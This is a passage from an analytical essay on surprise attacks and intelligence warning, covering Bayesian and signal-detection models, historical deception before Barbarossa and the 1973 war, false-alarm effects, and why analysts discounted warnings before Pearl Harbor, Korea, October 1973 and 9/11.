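Zlotnick found a related problem in the last days of a crisis. When a large country threatens a small one, "no invasion" can mean either that nothing will happen or that the large country will apply every pressure short of invading. By the time its troops move, its threats and propaganda have already ruled out the first possibility. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour would also move troops, so the movement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the estimated chance of invasion. The most dramatic signs may therefore deserve little weight when they arrive, even if they look decisive after an invasion. This is a problem of logic, separate from hindsight bias.

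Reports also go out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was only defensive, but those assurances became weaker evidence with each month because governments change their minds. An analyst's trust in a source can also depend on whether the analyst already believes what the source reports. Someone who thought Moscow would never be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba had a reason to disbelieve refugees who said they had seen them. Bayes' rule does not correct this error, because the error is in the likelihood ratio that the analyst supplies.

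The CIA's trials gave mixed results. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an agency paper on three such studies, says the Middle East study was the most complex and its analyses were less satisfying than those of the other two.

Independent evidence would make attacks much easier to detect. Detectability grows with the square root of the number of independent sources, so five independent warning systems, each with a d′ of 2, would together reach about 4.5. They could catch 90 per cent of attacks, and more than half of their warnings would be true. But five systems that watch the same army would do much worse, because the same exercise can mislead all of them.

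### Pearl Harbor as a calculation

Blum and Paté-Cornell applied this kind of reasoning to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. They modeled an imaginary analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division. Every 12 hours from 27 November 1941, she updates her estimate of where the Japanese carriers are going, then either alerts her chiefs or waits for more evidence.

The analyst starts with probabilities for six possible targets, and for whether the carriers have orders to go there at once or may delay. Blum and Paté-Cornell based these on what American officers wrote at the time. After talks with Japan break down and reports arrive that Japanese task forces are forming, she gives Manila Bay an 85.5 per cent chance of being the target and Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is, 9.5 per cent. She also uses a map of the Pacific divided into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance a fleet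 covers in a day at 27 knots, and a rule for how likely a fleet with a given target is to move from one triangle to the next. The carriers start at Sasebo in southern Japan, because American intelligence officers believed they were there on 26 November.

The only evidence after that is radio silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged it 80 per cent likely if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the ocean. They put it at 50 per cent if the carriers were near one of the targets, and 20 per cent if they were near China or the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. They also allowed for the chance that the American listening stations were not working.

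Carriers that had gone straight to Manila would soon have been close to it, where silence was less likely. Each silent half-day therefore made an immediate attack on Manila less likely. It became more likely that the carriers were either still at home and would attack Manila later, or crossing the open ocean towards Oahu. Silence was equally likely in home waters and in mid-ocean, so it gave no reason to favour one of these explanations over the other. Naval intelligence settled on the first and gave too little thought to the second, a misreading that Blum and Paté-Cornell criticise.

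Even after this silence, the analyst would have put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 per cent on 6 December, because she had started with such a strong belief that Manila would be the target. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimate that continued silence would have taken much longer than ten days to change her mind.

Yet the best decision in Blum and Paté-Cornell's model is to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the estimated chance of one was too small to show on their graph. This is mainly because they set the loss from an unwarned strike on Oahu at 100,000 times the cost of an alert. Under the simple threshold rule, that ratio justifies an alert whenever the chance of an attack is above about one in 100,000. The model is more complicated than this rule, because it also gives the analyst a reason to wait and assumes that the fleet needs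 two days' notice.

Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the papers of senior officials, found no record of how they weighed these costs, and say that the figures rest only on their own "sense of history." The alert of 2 December is therefore weak evidence that better reasoning would have saved the fleet. Their reading of the radio silence is more persuasive, although they chose the likelihoods knowing where the carriers had gone, and a lower figure for silence in mid-ocean would have delayed the alert. They also acknowledge that such a model cannot show an analyst that her starting beliefs are wrong, and that it covers only attacks someone has already imagined. Oahu is in the model because a few officers had written about an attack there. Had they not, the model would have failed because of what Schelling called a "poverty of expectations."

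### Scoring the analysts

McClelland wants intelligence agencies to use signal detection theory to measure their performance. Analysts would give each prediction a probability or a clear category, and researchers would later compare the predictions with what happened and calculate d′.

McClelland rejects the simpler measure of how often analysts are right, because in the running example a staff that never warned of anything would be right in 99.9 per cent of weeks. Counting misses is misleading too, because a staff can reduce them by issuing more warnings. If an agency catches more attacks after a reform, d′ shows whether it has become better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary activity or has only lowered its threshold for warning. Without such records, he says, the public judges agencies on a few spectacular failures, distorted by hindsight, and ignores the many days on which they were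 right.

Vague language is the main practical obstacle. McClelland searched several years of unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of American intelligence agencies. Each had a standard page defining words such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly", but the judgements rarely used those words. They more often used "could", and no outcome can disprove a claim that something could happen.

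McClelland's evidence that scoring improves performance comes from other fields. Dutch weather forecasters learned after a year that they were overforecasting, and were much more accurate the next year. In American hospitals that reported infection rates to a national system, bloodstream infections in intensive care fell by 31 to 43 per cent during the 1990s, though better treatment may have contributed. Weather forecasters also get feedback within a day. Analysts can get similar practice on routine questions, such as whether a government will fall this month, but that skill may not carry over to surprise attacks. The strongest argument for scoring is that it would let agencies test their methods, many of which he says nobody has properly evaluated.

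### Where the numbers run out

If a country is attacked once every 1,000 weeks on average, it would take about 190 years to observe ten attacks, which is still too few to estimate a hit rate precisely. Pooling attacks from many countries gives a larger sample but mixes different enemies and intelligence services. Zlotnick faced the problem of rare cases when he considered testing Bayes' rule on current events. The status quo continues in almost any week, so researchers would learn little from a test about the cases they care about, and they cannot pick out the surprises in advance.

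The shape of the curves is uncertain too. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, compared hit rates with false-alarm rates in laboratory experiments and in several practical fields. Bell curves fitted the data well, but the two curves often had different spreads, whereas the running example uses equal spreads. This may not matter much for moderate thresholds, but the figure of 1.5 per cent depends on scores that would occur in about one ordinary week in 68,000, and nobody has data on weeks like that. The figure shows the direction of the effect but is not a measurement.

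More data would not settle how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable balance between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment". In the running example, an official who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would choose to catch 44 per cent of attacks, while one who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad would choose to catch 84 per cent, even if they agreed on all the evidence. How bad an error is can also change as warnings accumulate, though the rule treats every week separately. Leaders who have sat through 159 false alarms may not act on the next warning. Some of those alarms may even have prevented an attack, but a scoring system would count them as errors.

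An intelligent enemy can also learn where the threshold is and stay below it. American airport security therefore assigns checks partly at random. Passengers with a low-risk score are more likely to get a quick check, but nobody is guaranteed one. Scurich and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness, assuming that the two kinds of passenger are equally common and the two errors equally bad. With a d′ of 1, a practical amount of randomness raised the expected loss from errors by 10 to 30 per cent. With a d′ of 2, which means better evidence, a moderate amount nearly doubled it.

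Chance doesn't help much if the enemy can change the evidence. Suppose the staff has set its threshold for a d′ of 2 and catches 84 per cent of attacks. If the attacker halves d′ by disguising his preparations, the staff will catch only 50 per cent. Its false alarms will stay at 159 per 1,000 weeks because ordinary weeks look the same as before. The staff may therefore not find out that it is detecting fewer attacks until one gets through.

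## How do attackers make preparations look ordinary?

An attacker watches the victim, works out which signs the victim relies on, and changes them. If the victim goes on alert, the attacker can also postpone the attack and try again once the alert is over. A storm, by contrast, develops in the same way whether or not anyone forecasts it, so meteorologists can learn from past storms which signs to look for.

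An attacker can make a warning sign less informative by hiding it when he is about to attack, or by producing it repeatedly when he isn't. Attackers usually do some of both.

### Four ways to disguise an attack

Secrecy is the simplest method. Most of the Egyptian soldiers who crossed the Suez Canal in October 1973 learned only that day that they were going to war. But secrecy is rarely complete. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, studied major operations from 1914 to 1968 and found that in every case of surprise the victims had some more or less specific warning. In late May 1941 an informant told Louis Lochner, the Associated Press bureau chief in Berlin, that German troops would march into Russia at 3 a.m. on the fourth Sunday in June, the morning they invaded.

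An attacker who cannot hide his troops can give them an innocent reason to be there. Egypt held large exercises every autumn and announced another for the start of October 1973. Practicing a crossing of the Suez Canal requires troops, ammunition and bridging equipment at the canal, so the announced exercise accounted for nearly everything the Israelis could see from the other bank.

Repeated mobilisations gradually make a call-up look ordinary. Egypt called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in the first nine months of 1973, roughly once a fortnight. If an army always calls up reservists before it attacks, but also does so in half of all other weeks, a call-up only doubles the odds that an attack is coming.

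Some of these false alarms are unintended. Whaley found that about 44 per cent of the operations he studied started late, mostly because of bad weather or poor administration. Hitler postponed his invasion of France and the Low Countries many times in the winter of 1939–40. Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence, told the Dutch the planned dates, but one after another passed without an attack. His reports were accurate when he made them, but the postponements had damaged his credibility by the time he gave the right date in May 1940.

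The fourth method is to plant a false explanation, as Germany did before Barbarossa, its invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany could not hide some three million men near the border, so its officials spread the story that the divisions were training there to invade Britain, out of range of British bombers. They also encouraged rumours that Hitler would present Stalin with demands before using force. Anyone who believed the rumours could take each new division as pressure before negotiations, and expect an ultimatum to give some days' notice. Whaley thought the most reliable deceptions worked this way, by leaving the evidence ambiguous and giving it one possible meaning that the victim already expected.

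A victim who expects the enemy to lie may also dismiss accurate information. According to INSS's *Sudden Attack*, a review of a book by the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, Soviet troops in 1941 and Israeli troops in 1973 captured members of enemy patrols whose accounts clearly pointed to war. Stalin and Eli Zeira, Israel's director of military intelligence, treated the accounts as deception or provocation. Leaders in both countries also worried that raising the alert might cause escalation, and Soviet leaders worried that shooting down German reconnaissance aircraft might do the same.

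### How often deception accompanied surprise

Whaley identified 68 major operations between 1914 and 1968 that involved strategic surprise, deception or both. Fifty involved both, 11 achieved surprise without deception, and in 7 the attacker attempted deception but failed to achieve surprise. Deception accompanied 82 per cent of the surprises, and 88 per cent of the deceptions led to surprise. The link was weaker in smaller, tactical operations, where 25 of 44 surprises involved deception.

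These percentages don't show how much deception adds, because the list of 68 leaves out every major attack that involved neither deception nor surprise. Whaley's casualty figures include such attacks, so they are more useful. The table leaves out the most extreme tenth of cases.

| Type of operation | Number | Average losses of the side attacked, for each loss of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
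| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

A CIA article on Whaley's work gives more dramatic ratios, 15 to 1 with surprise and 1.7 to 1 without, but a few mass surrenders account for much of the difference. It also reports that only one of 50 attacks that achieved intense surprise ended in defeat, compared with 30 of 50 that began without surprise. Attackers who use deception probably plan the rest of the operation better too, which may explain some of the difference. Whaley also knew the result of each battle when he judged how intense the surprise had been.

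### Saving a deception for when it matters

Most tricks work only once or twice. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled German spies in Britain and had them send mostly accurate reports for years. In 1944 it used the trust those reports had earned to persuade the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main landing would come near Calais. Using the spies for a smaller lie in 1942 might have exposed them.

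*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) examines when someone in this position should act. It also covers other resources that may be lost once used, such as a broken enemy code or a secret weapon. Its introductory example is a game in which a die sets the stakes and waiting for a better roll costs money. A player who always acts on the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, but waiting for a six loses $3 on average.

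Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, adapt the model to computer attacks. In each period the attacker sees the current stakes, s, and knows only how likely different stakes are in future. P is the chance that the resource survives the period if he leaves it unused, and S is the chance that it survives if he uses it. Future gains count for less than present ones, by a factor w for each period. If V is the value of still having the resource, using it now is worth s + wSV and holding it back is worth wPV. He should therefore use it only when

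**s > w(P − S)V**

The right-hand side is what he expects to lose by revealing the trick. V itself depends on how he plays. If he acts whenever the stakes reach some threshold, p is the chance of that happening in a given period, and G is his average gain when it does, then

**V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]**

In this example, a deception has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if unused and a 10 per cent chance if used, with w = 0.9, and a die again sets the stakes. In the middle column of the table, taken from Axelrod and Iliev, the stakes equal the number rolled. The last column applies their formula to stakes that double with each number (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32). This is closer to international politics, where a few events matter far more than the rest.

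| The attacker acts on a roll of | Value if stakes run from 1 to 6 | Value if stakes double from 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.85 | 11.5 |
| 2 or more | 4.14 | 12.8 |
| 3 or more | **4.29** | 14.3 |
| 4 or more | 4.20 | 15.7 |
| 5 or more | 3.74 | **16.3** |
| 6 | 2.60 | 13.9 |

With even stakes, the attacker does best to act on a roll of three or more. With doubling stakes, he does best to wait for a five or a six, so he behaves normally in two-thirds of periods.

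While the stakes are low, a state that is saving a deception for later acts just like one that has none. Both are about equally likely to keep ten minor agreements, so that record is little evidence of whether a state will keep a major one. A good record does make it less likely that the state is a careless or impatient enemy, since such an enemy would have cheated earlier. It is also stronger evidence if the earlier stakes were as high as the present ones. Axelrod suggests designing treaties with this in mind. For example, two armies can withdraw in stages of similar importance, so that the benefit of cheating never rises sharply from one stage to the next.

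Axelrod also concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large, and that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. A state that trusts its satellites gives the enemy a reason to stage what they photograph. Whaley similarly thought that surveillance was improving faster than concealment, so surprise would depend more and more on deception, but he had no count of all military operations with which to test this.

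Real attackers don't always wait, and the model favours early use when the secret may soon become useless. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have discovered and fixed. They also describe an apparent mistake by China, which cut off exports of rare earths, minerals used in electronics, during a 2010 dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and China lost a threat it could have saved for a more serious dispute. The model also treats the victim as passive. A victim who understood it would become more suspicious as the stakes rose, and the attacker would have to allow for that.

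### Why a reckless plan is easier to hide

Michael Handel wrote that the riskier a plan is, "the less likely it seems, and the less risky it becomes." The risk falls because a victim who thinks the plan is mad does not guard against it.

Suppose one plan has an 80 per cent chance of working against an unprepared enemy and a 40 per cent chance against a prepared one, while a bolder plan has chances of 90 and 10 per cent. If the enemy is as likely as not to be ready for either plan, the first is better, with a 60 per cent chance of success against 50 for the second. But if the enemy expects the first plan and is 90 per cent likely to be ready for it, and thinks the second so foolish that he is only 10 per cent likely to be ready, the first plan's chance falls to 44 per cent and the second's rises to 82. The enemy's disbelief reduces only the danger that he will be alert. The bolder plan can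 still fail because of bad weather, a shortage of fuel or what the enemy does the following month.

Wirtz's *Theory of Surprise*, which builds on Handel, explains who gambles on surprise and why it often succeeds. Surprise briefly leaves the attacker without an active opponent, so a raid that would be hopeless against resistance becomes a matter of transport and timing. This is most valuable to the weaker side, which cannot win a long contest of strength. The stronger side can usually win without surprise and often prefers to announce its threats, hoping the enemy will give in. It therefore judges its enemy's options by what would work against an alert defender, and dismisses plans that rely on surprise.

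The hijackings of 11 September 2001 fit this account well. There were too few hijackers to control an aircraft against determined passengers, and adding more would have increased the risk of discovery. On the fourth plane, passengers learned by telephone what was happening and stopped the attack. At Pearl Harbor, the first wave of Japanese aircraft apparently suffered few losses, but by the time the second wave had left, the Japanese had lost 29 aircraft. Wirtz thinks this is why the side that achieves surprise can win a battle and still lose the war.

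His theory also explains why good analysts can be wrong about an enemy who is making a mistake. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, most American analysts dismissed reports that the Communists planned to start an uprising in South Vietnam, because they believed, correctly, that the population would not join one. In September 1962 the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba because it would be too risky, and Khrushchev's own advisers had warned him that the American reaction would cancel any gain. To warn correctly in either case, an analyst would have had to tell her superiors that the enemy was about to do something unwise.

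Weakness makes a gamble on surprise more likely, but strong states attempt surprise too. Wirtz accepts this but says they seldom stake everything on it. The United States hoped the atomic bombs would shock Japan into surrender in 1945, yet it kept preparing to invade. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, uses a bargaining model to show that a strong state may pretend to be weak. In a crisis it normally wants to look strong to get a better deal, but if war comes, it gains from an enemy who has underestimated it. A quiet border might therefore mean that the other side is weak or that it is pretending to be.

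### Do false alarms wear down the response?

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt and Syria meant to attack in May. Zeira thought war very unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger more seriously, and the army raised its readiness in an alert code-named Blue-White. It brought forward purchases and sped up the formation of new units. No attack came, and the alert ended in August. It had cost money, and Zeira had apparently been right, which strengthened his position when similar signs appeared in the autumn.

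People often use the term "cry-wolf effect" for two different reactions to a false alarm. Leaders may reasonably conclude that a particular sign or source is unreliable, or they may tire of alerts and ignore a sign that is as reliable as before. Both reactions weaken the response to the next warning, which is what an attacker wants.

Whaley's data give modest support to the idea that false alarms help attackers. False alerts preceded 17 of the 102 operations that achieved surprise, and only 3 of the 61 that did not. But victims can also be surprised without them, since 85 of the 102 surprises had no false alert beforehand.

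Tornadoes provide more cases to study. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries, after allowing for other differences. They inferred from these casualties that people had stopped responding to warnings, but did not measure responses directly.

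Surveys of whether false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings have given conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict what residents believed the rate to be, so it is unclear how it affected their behaviour. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

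In laboratory studies, the effect of false alarms depends on whether the experimenter measures fear or decisions. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he told people to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Their bodies showed less fear the second time. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. The volunteers made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

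These studies suggest that false alarms sometimes weaken the response to warnings, and that a warning service would gain little from reducing them slightly. It is uncertain how far this applies to governments. Leaders have more reason to hold back after a false alarm, because calling up an army disrupts a whole economy, while sheltering for half an hour barely disrupts a family's day. Attackers, unlike storms, can also cause false alarms on purpose. Sadat claimed in his memoirs that he had never intended to attack in May 1973 and had staged the scare to mislead Israel. But he had an obvious motive to present a change of plan as a trick, and according to other accounts, he postponed a real attack.

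### Warnings that prevent the attack

A third possibility is that the Israeli alert helped deter Sadat. People can tell when a tornado warning was false, because no tornado came and a warning cannot stop one. When an army mobilises and no attack follows, the enemy may never have planned one, may have postponed it for other reasons, or may have changed his mind because of the mobilisation. These cases look the same to the victim but call for opposite lessons, because a government should react more slowly to the next bluff and just as quickly to the next real threat.

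Deterrence also distorts the record of a warning service. The staff in the earlier example gives warning of 84 per cent of attacks. If its alerts lead the enemy to call off half of the attacks it detects, those successes are recorded as false alarms, while all the attacks it misses go ahead. The staff will then have given warning of just under three-quarters of the attacks that happen. If alerts deter nine in ten of the detected attacks, the figure falls to about a third, even though the staff detects attacks as well as before and the country is much safer.

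An alert that can prevent a war is worth more than one that only reduces losses, so a government that expects its alerts to deter should act on weaker evidence. It should require stronger evidence if an alert might start the war. Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, later defended Soviet inaction in 1941 by saying that responding to the warnings would have given Hitler an excuse to attack sooner. Hitler had already decided to invade, so the argument fails in that case, but Stalin could not be sure of that at the time. To find out whether an alert deterred an attack or was never needed, a government needs evidence from the other side, such as captured papers or reports from an agent close to the enemy's leaders. This evidence may never arrive, and when it does, it usually comes too late for the next decision.

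## Why do analysts and leaders discount the signs they have?

Deception works only if the victim accepts the innocent explanation, and victims have often done so despite strong evidence against it. Writers on surprise attack explain this in three ways. The psychological explanation is that people interpret reports in light of what they already believe. The organisational explanation is that secrecy, separate agencies, rank and routine keep reports from people who could use them. The political explanation is that leaders discount warnings that, if true, would make their policies collapse. Most writers combine these explanations, but each suggests a different remedy, so it matters which factor contributed most to a given failure.

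### How the Israeli conception survived

Before the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its air force. It also believed that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. These beliefs, which Israelis later called "the conception", came from good secret sources and had several times led analysts to predict correctly that no war was coming. By most later accounts, President Sadat changed his strategy in 1972 and settled for a limited attack with the weapons he had. The Agranat Commission (1974) concluded that the conception was obsolete by then.

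In the weeks before the 1973 war, Israeli analysts found a harmless explanation for nearly every report. They put the Egyptian build-up down to the annual exercise. They thought Syria had moved its army to the Golan Heights because it feared an Israeli attack, which was plausible, since Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian fighters on 13 September. Later that month King Hussein of Jordan secretly met the prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her of war. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that he had just heard the views of Sadat and the Syrian president at first hand in Cairo. But anyone who believed that Syria would wait for Egypt, and that Egypt was not ready, could discount what Hussein said about Syrian preparations.

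On the night of 4 October the Israelis learned that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families from Syria. Zeira, the director of military intelligence, later testified that this troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. He kept his estimate anyway, and his research department still held to the conception a few hours before the war began.

Most of these explanations were reasonable on their own, but the mistake was to judge the reports one at a time. Suppose again that an attack comes in one week in 1,000, and that seven independent reports arrive, each three times as likely before an attack as at other times. One analyst compares each report with her original estimate, sees that it raises the chance of an attack only from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and sets it aside, so she is never alarmed however many arrive. Another analyst, who updates her estimate after each report,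 puts the chance at 69 per cent after all seven.

That total is too high if a single innocent cause, such as an exercise, accounts for several of the reports. But the Israelis needed separate innocent explanations for the Egyptian army, the Syrian army and the Soviet families, and they never found one for the families. An analyst can make a reasonable check on a belief before the outcome is known by counting how many unrelated explanations it requires.

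American agencies also thought war unlikely, which helped strengthen the Israeli conception, according to the Israeli researchers Vanetik and Shalom. But the Americans had based much of their estimate on Israel's, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it looked.

Some Israelis think the conception is blamed too much for the 1973 surprise. In *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War*, the journalist Oren traces this explanation to the five members of the Agranat Commission. He adds that the Hebrew word for it has become an insult, although nobody can plan operations without working assumptions. A shared belief also cannot explain why several Israeli officers expected war.

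### Did particular people matter?

Uri Bar-Joseph and the American political scientist Rose McDermott argue that particular people mattered a great deal. Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018) discuss Bar-Joseph and McDermott's book, *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15*, which includes replies from both writers. In his reply, Bar-Joseph argues against Wohlstetter that in 1973 Zeira and Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, faced much the same mixture of signals and noise but reached very different conclusions. Because the mixture cannot explain the difference, he looks for an explanation in how each man processed the reports.

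Bar-Joseph and McDermott stress two traits, a high need for cognitive closure (the wish to settle a question and stop thinking about it) and narcissism, which makes people sensitive to criticism and slow to trust others. Their main example from 1973 is the "special means of collection", secret listening devices that Israeli leaders regarded as insurance against a surprise. Zeira refused to activate them as the crisis grew, and according to Bar-Joseph he misled the political leaders by not telling them. Zeira's defence, as INSS reports it, was that he did not pass his own responsibilities up to his superiors.

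The book tests the theory by comparing each surprise with a later episode in the same war. After the German invasion, Stalin began to listen to his intelligence services. He accepted their judgement that Japan would not attack Siberia, and moved troops west in time for the battle of Moscow. On 12 October 1973 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told a meeting of Meir's inner circle that Egypt was preparing a new offensive. Israel dropped its plans for a ceasefire and defeated the attack. But General MacArthur did not learn from North Korea's surprise invasion in June 1950, and China's intervention surprised the Americans again that autumn.

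This design improves on most earlier studies, which looked only at failures, but it has weak points. Reviewer Jeffrey Friedman observes that people presumably find it harder to dismiss signs of an attack once a war has started. Another reviewer, Joshua Rovner, asks what evidence would prove the theory wrong. Stalin's paranoia is supposed to explain why he took the warnings of 1941 for a British trick, yet he was not paranoid about Hitler. Bar-Joseph and McDermott attribute this exception to childhood abuse, which they say had led him to identify with aggressors. They then need another factor, a new fear of being wrong, to explain why he listened before the battle of Moscow.

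Zeira's record raises a similar doubt, because he had the same personality and the same conception during the alert of May 1973, when he was apparently right and the chief of staff, Elazar, was wrong. When officers disagree, some will also be right by luck. The case against Zeira is strongest on the listening devices, because a director who shared his view of Egypt could still have switched them on and told his superiors the truth.

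### Secrecy, rank and routine

No settled belief ruled out an attack by al-Qaida in 2001. Small Wars Journal points out that the US government knew the group well and was responding to it, though slowly and inadequately. But the government lacked tactical warning.

The 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry that reported in 2004, traced individual reports through the agencies, including those about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers on the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaida, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. In March it learned that Hazmi, who had also been at the meeting, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on the government's terrorist watchlist until late August 2001, when both were already in the United States. The FBI then gave the search for Mihdhar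 to a single agent in New York and marked it as routine, which allowed the agent 30 days. Criminal investigators wanted to help, but colleagues told them that legal rules forbade it. The commission found that everyone involved was confused about those rules.

Other reports were not passed on by the offices that received them. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. He addressed his memo to managers at headquarters, who did not see it until after the attacks. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who was learning to fly a jumbo jet, and then argued with headquarters about whether they had enough evidence to search his laptop. The commission thought the FBI might have taken Moussaoui more seriously if the Phoenix memo had circulated.

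The 9/11 Commission sorted the failures into four kinds: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The public charge against the CIA and the FBI was simpler, that they had failed to put together the information they had. BBC's *Lack of intelligence left the US vulnerable to attack at Pearl Harbor* adds that this kind of failure is easier to identify afterwards, as research on hindsight bias would predict. But the CIA had reason to put Mihdhar on the watchlist in January 2000 whatever he was planning, so recognising that failure does not depend on hindsight.

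Organisation mattered in Israel too, but the evidence there does not support simply sharing more intelligence. Secrecy kept Hagai Mann, the head of intelligence in Israel's Northern Command, from learning of King Hussein's visit. He still concluded that Syria was preparing for war, and Rami Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, concluded the same about Egypt from changes in its navy. Neither had full access to the secret sources behind the conception, which may have helped them reach these conclusions.

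Their views did not reach the leaders of military intelligence. In the Southern Command, the senior intelligence officer disregarded subordinates who expected an Egyptian attack. Communication was poor even at the top. In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, Gilboa, who later headed the research division, examines a warning from 5 October and stresses that the director of military intelligence and the chief of staff need to talk continually.

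### Policies that depend on the warning being wrong

In the autumn of 1950 MacArthur was advancing north through Korea, a campaign that made sense only if China stayed out. When his troops captured Chinese soldiers, his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, insisted they were North Koreans. Once Chinese units had obviously entered the country, he called them volunteers. Like Zeira, Willoughby explained reports away, but he did so to protect his commander's campaign. Officials in Washington hesitated to restrain MacArthur because they feared the political consequences.

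Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that the larger failures are usually the fault of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence* quotes Betts as saying that decision makers have most often made the most crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally, and collectors of information seldom. Betts attributed the major failures mainly to leaders' psychological attributes. He also thought that analysis and decision influence each other throughout, so nobody can separate an intelligence failure from a policy failure.

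People often cite the daily intelligence brief that President George W. Bush received on 6 August 2001, headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", as a warning of this kind. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* lists it among the warnings that changed nothing. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he took it as a historical account. It was the 36th item about bin Laden or al-Qaida in his briefs that year, and it gave no date or target. A president who believed every word would still have had to choose among expensive general precautions. Betts's argument better fits the slow response to al-Qaida over several years, when leaders had ample notice of the danger and time to act on it.

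October 1973 fits it less well. According to one of Betts's footnotes, that failure came largely from disregarding warning indicators because they contradicted finished estimates that played down the risk of war. Israeli leaders mostly believed what Zeira told them. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, a US Senate committee found that American decision makers had made the opposite mistake, concentrating on the latest raw reports and neglecting the analysis. Leaders would therefore draw conflicting lessons from the two cases about how much to trust analysts.

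In Israel, politics may have had its effect earlier, by influencing what people found believable. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) describes the official theory of "secure borders". The theory held that the lines Israel had occupied since June 1967 were so strong that any attack was bound to fail, and that this would deter the Arab states from launching a full-scale war. To accept that Egypt was about to attack, the government would have had to accept that a main argument for holding those lines was wrong.

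Policy can also shape an estimate before any report arrives. Chan (1979) argued in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* that people who assess or try to improve warnings must consider the policy context in which others make and use them, as well as their accuracy. For example, American intelligence did not treat Asia as a priority in early 1950, so it had collected little on North Korea, and the invasion that June surprised most of its analysts. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes a "streetlight effect" that can make such a gap last. A service asks its collectors about dangers it already knows, so their answers concern those dangers and strengthen the picture it started with.

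The Americans also had a conception in 1950. According to INSS, they assumed that Stalin controlled North Korea's decisions and did not want a war before his nuclear arsenal was ready, so they thought a North Korean invasion was unlikely. Israel made the same kind of assumption when it believed that Syria would wait for Egypt. INSS doubts that better spying would have corrected the American error, because no secret report explained how relations between Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang worked.

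### Telling the explanations apart

Historians can partly separate the explanations by checking who saw which reports and what each person had at stake.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | One person saw all the reports and found a separate excuse for each, with no policy to protect | The same person changed his mind as soon as a missing report arrived | Choose and train people differently, and have them write down in advance what would change their minds |
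| Organisational | Nobody saw the reports together, and those who saw more were more worried | The people with the fullest access were the most confident | Share reports, combine agencies, give junior officers a route past their superiors |
| Political | Officials discounted whatever threatened a policy, and governments without that policy read the same reports correctly | Governments with nothing at stake made the same mistake | Have people outside the policy review it, or make plans that do not need the belief to be true |

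The handling of Mihdhar and Hazmi supports the organisational explanation about access to information, but October 1973 is evidence against it. Comparing governments is less conclusive. The United States misjudged Egypt in 1973 even though it had no theory of secure borders to defend, which seems to count against a political explanation, but its estimate was not independent of Israel's.

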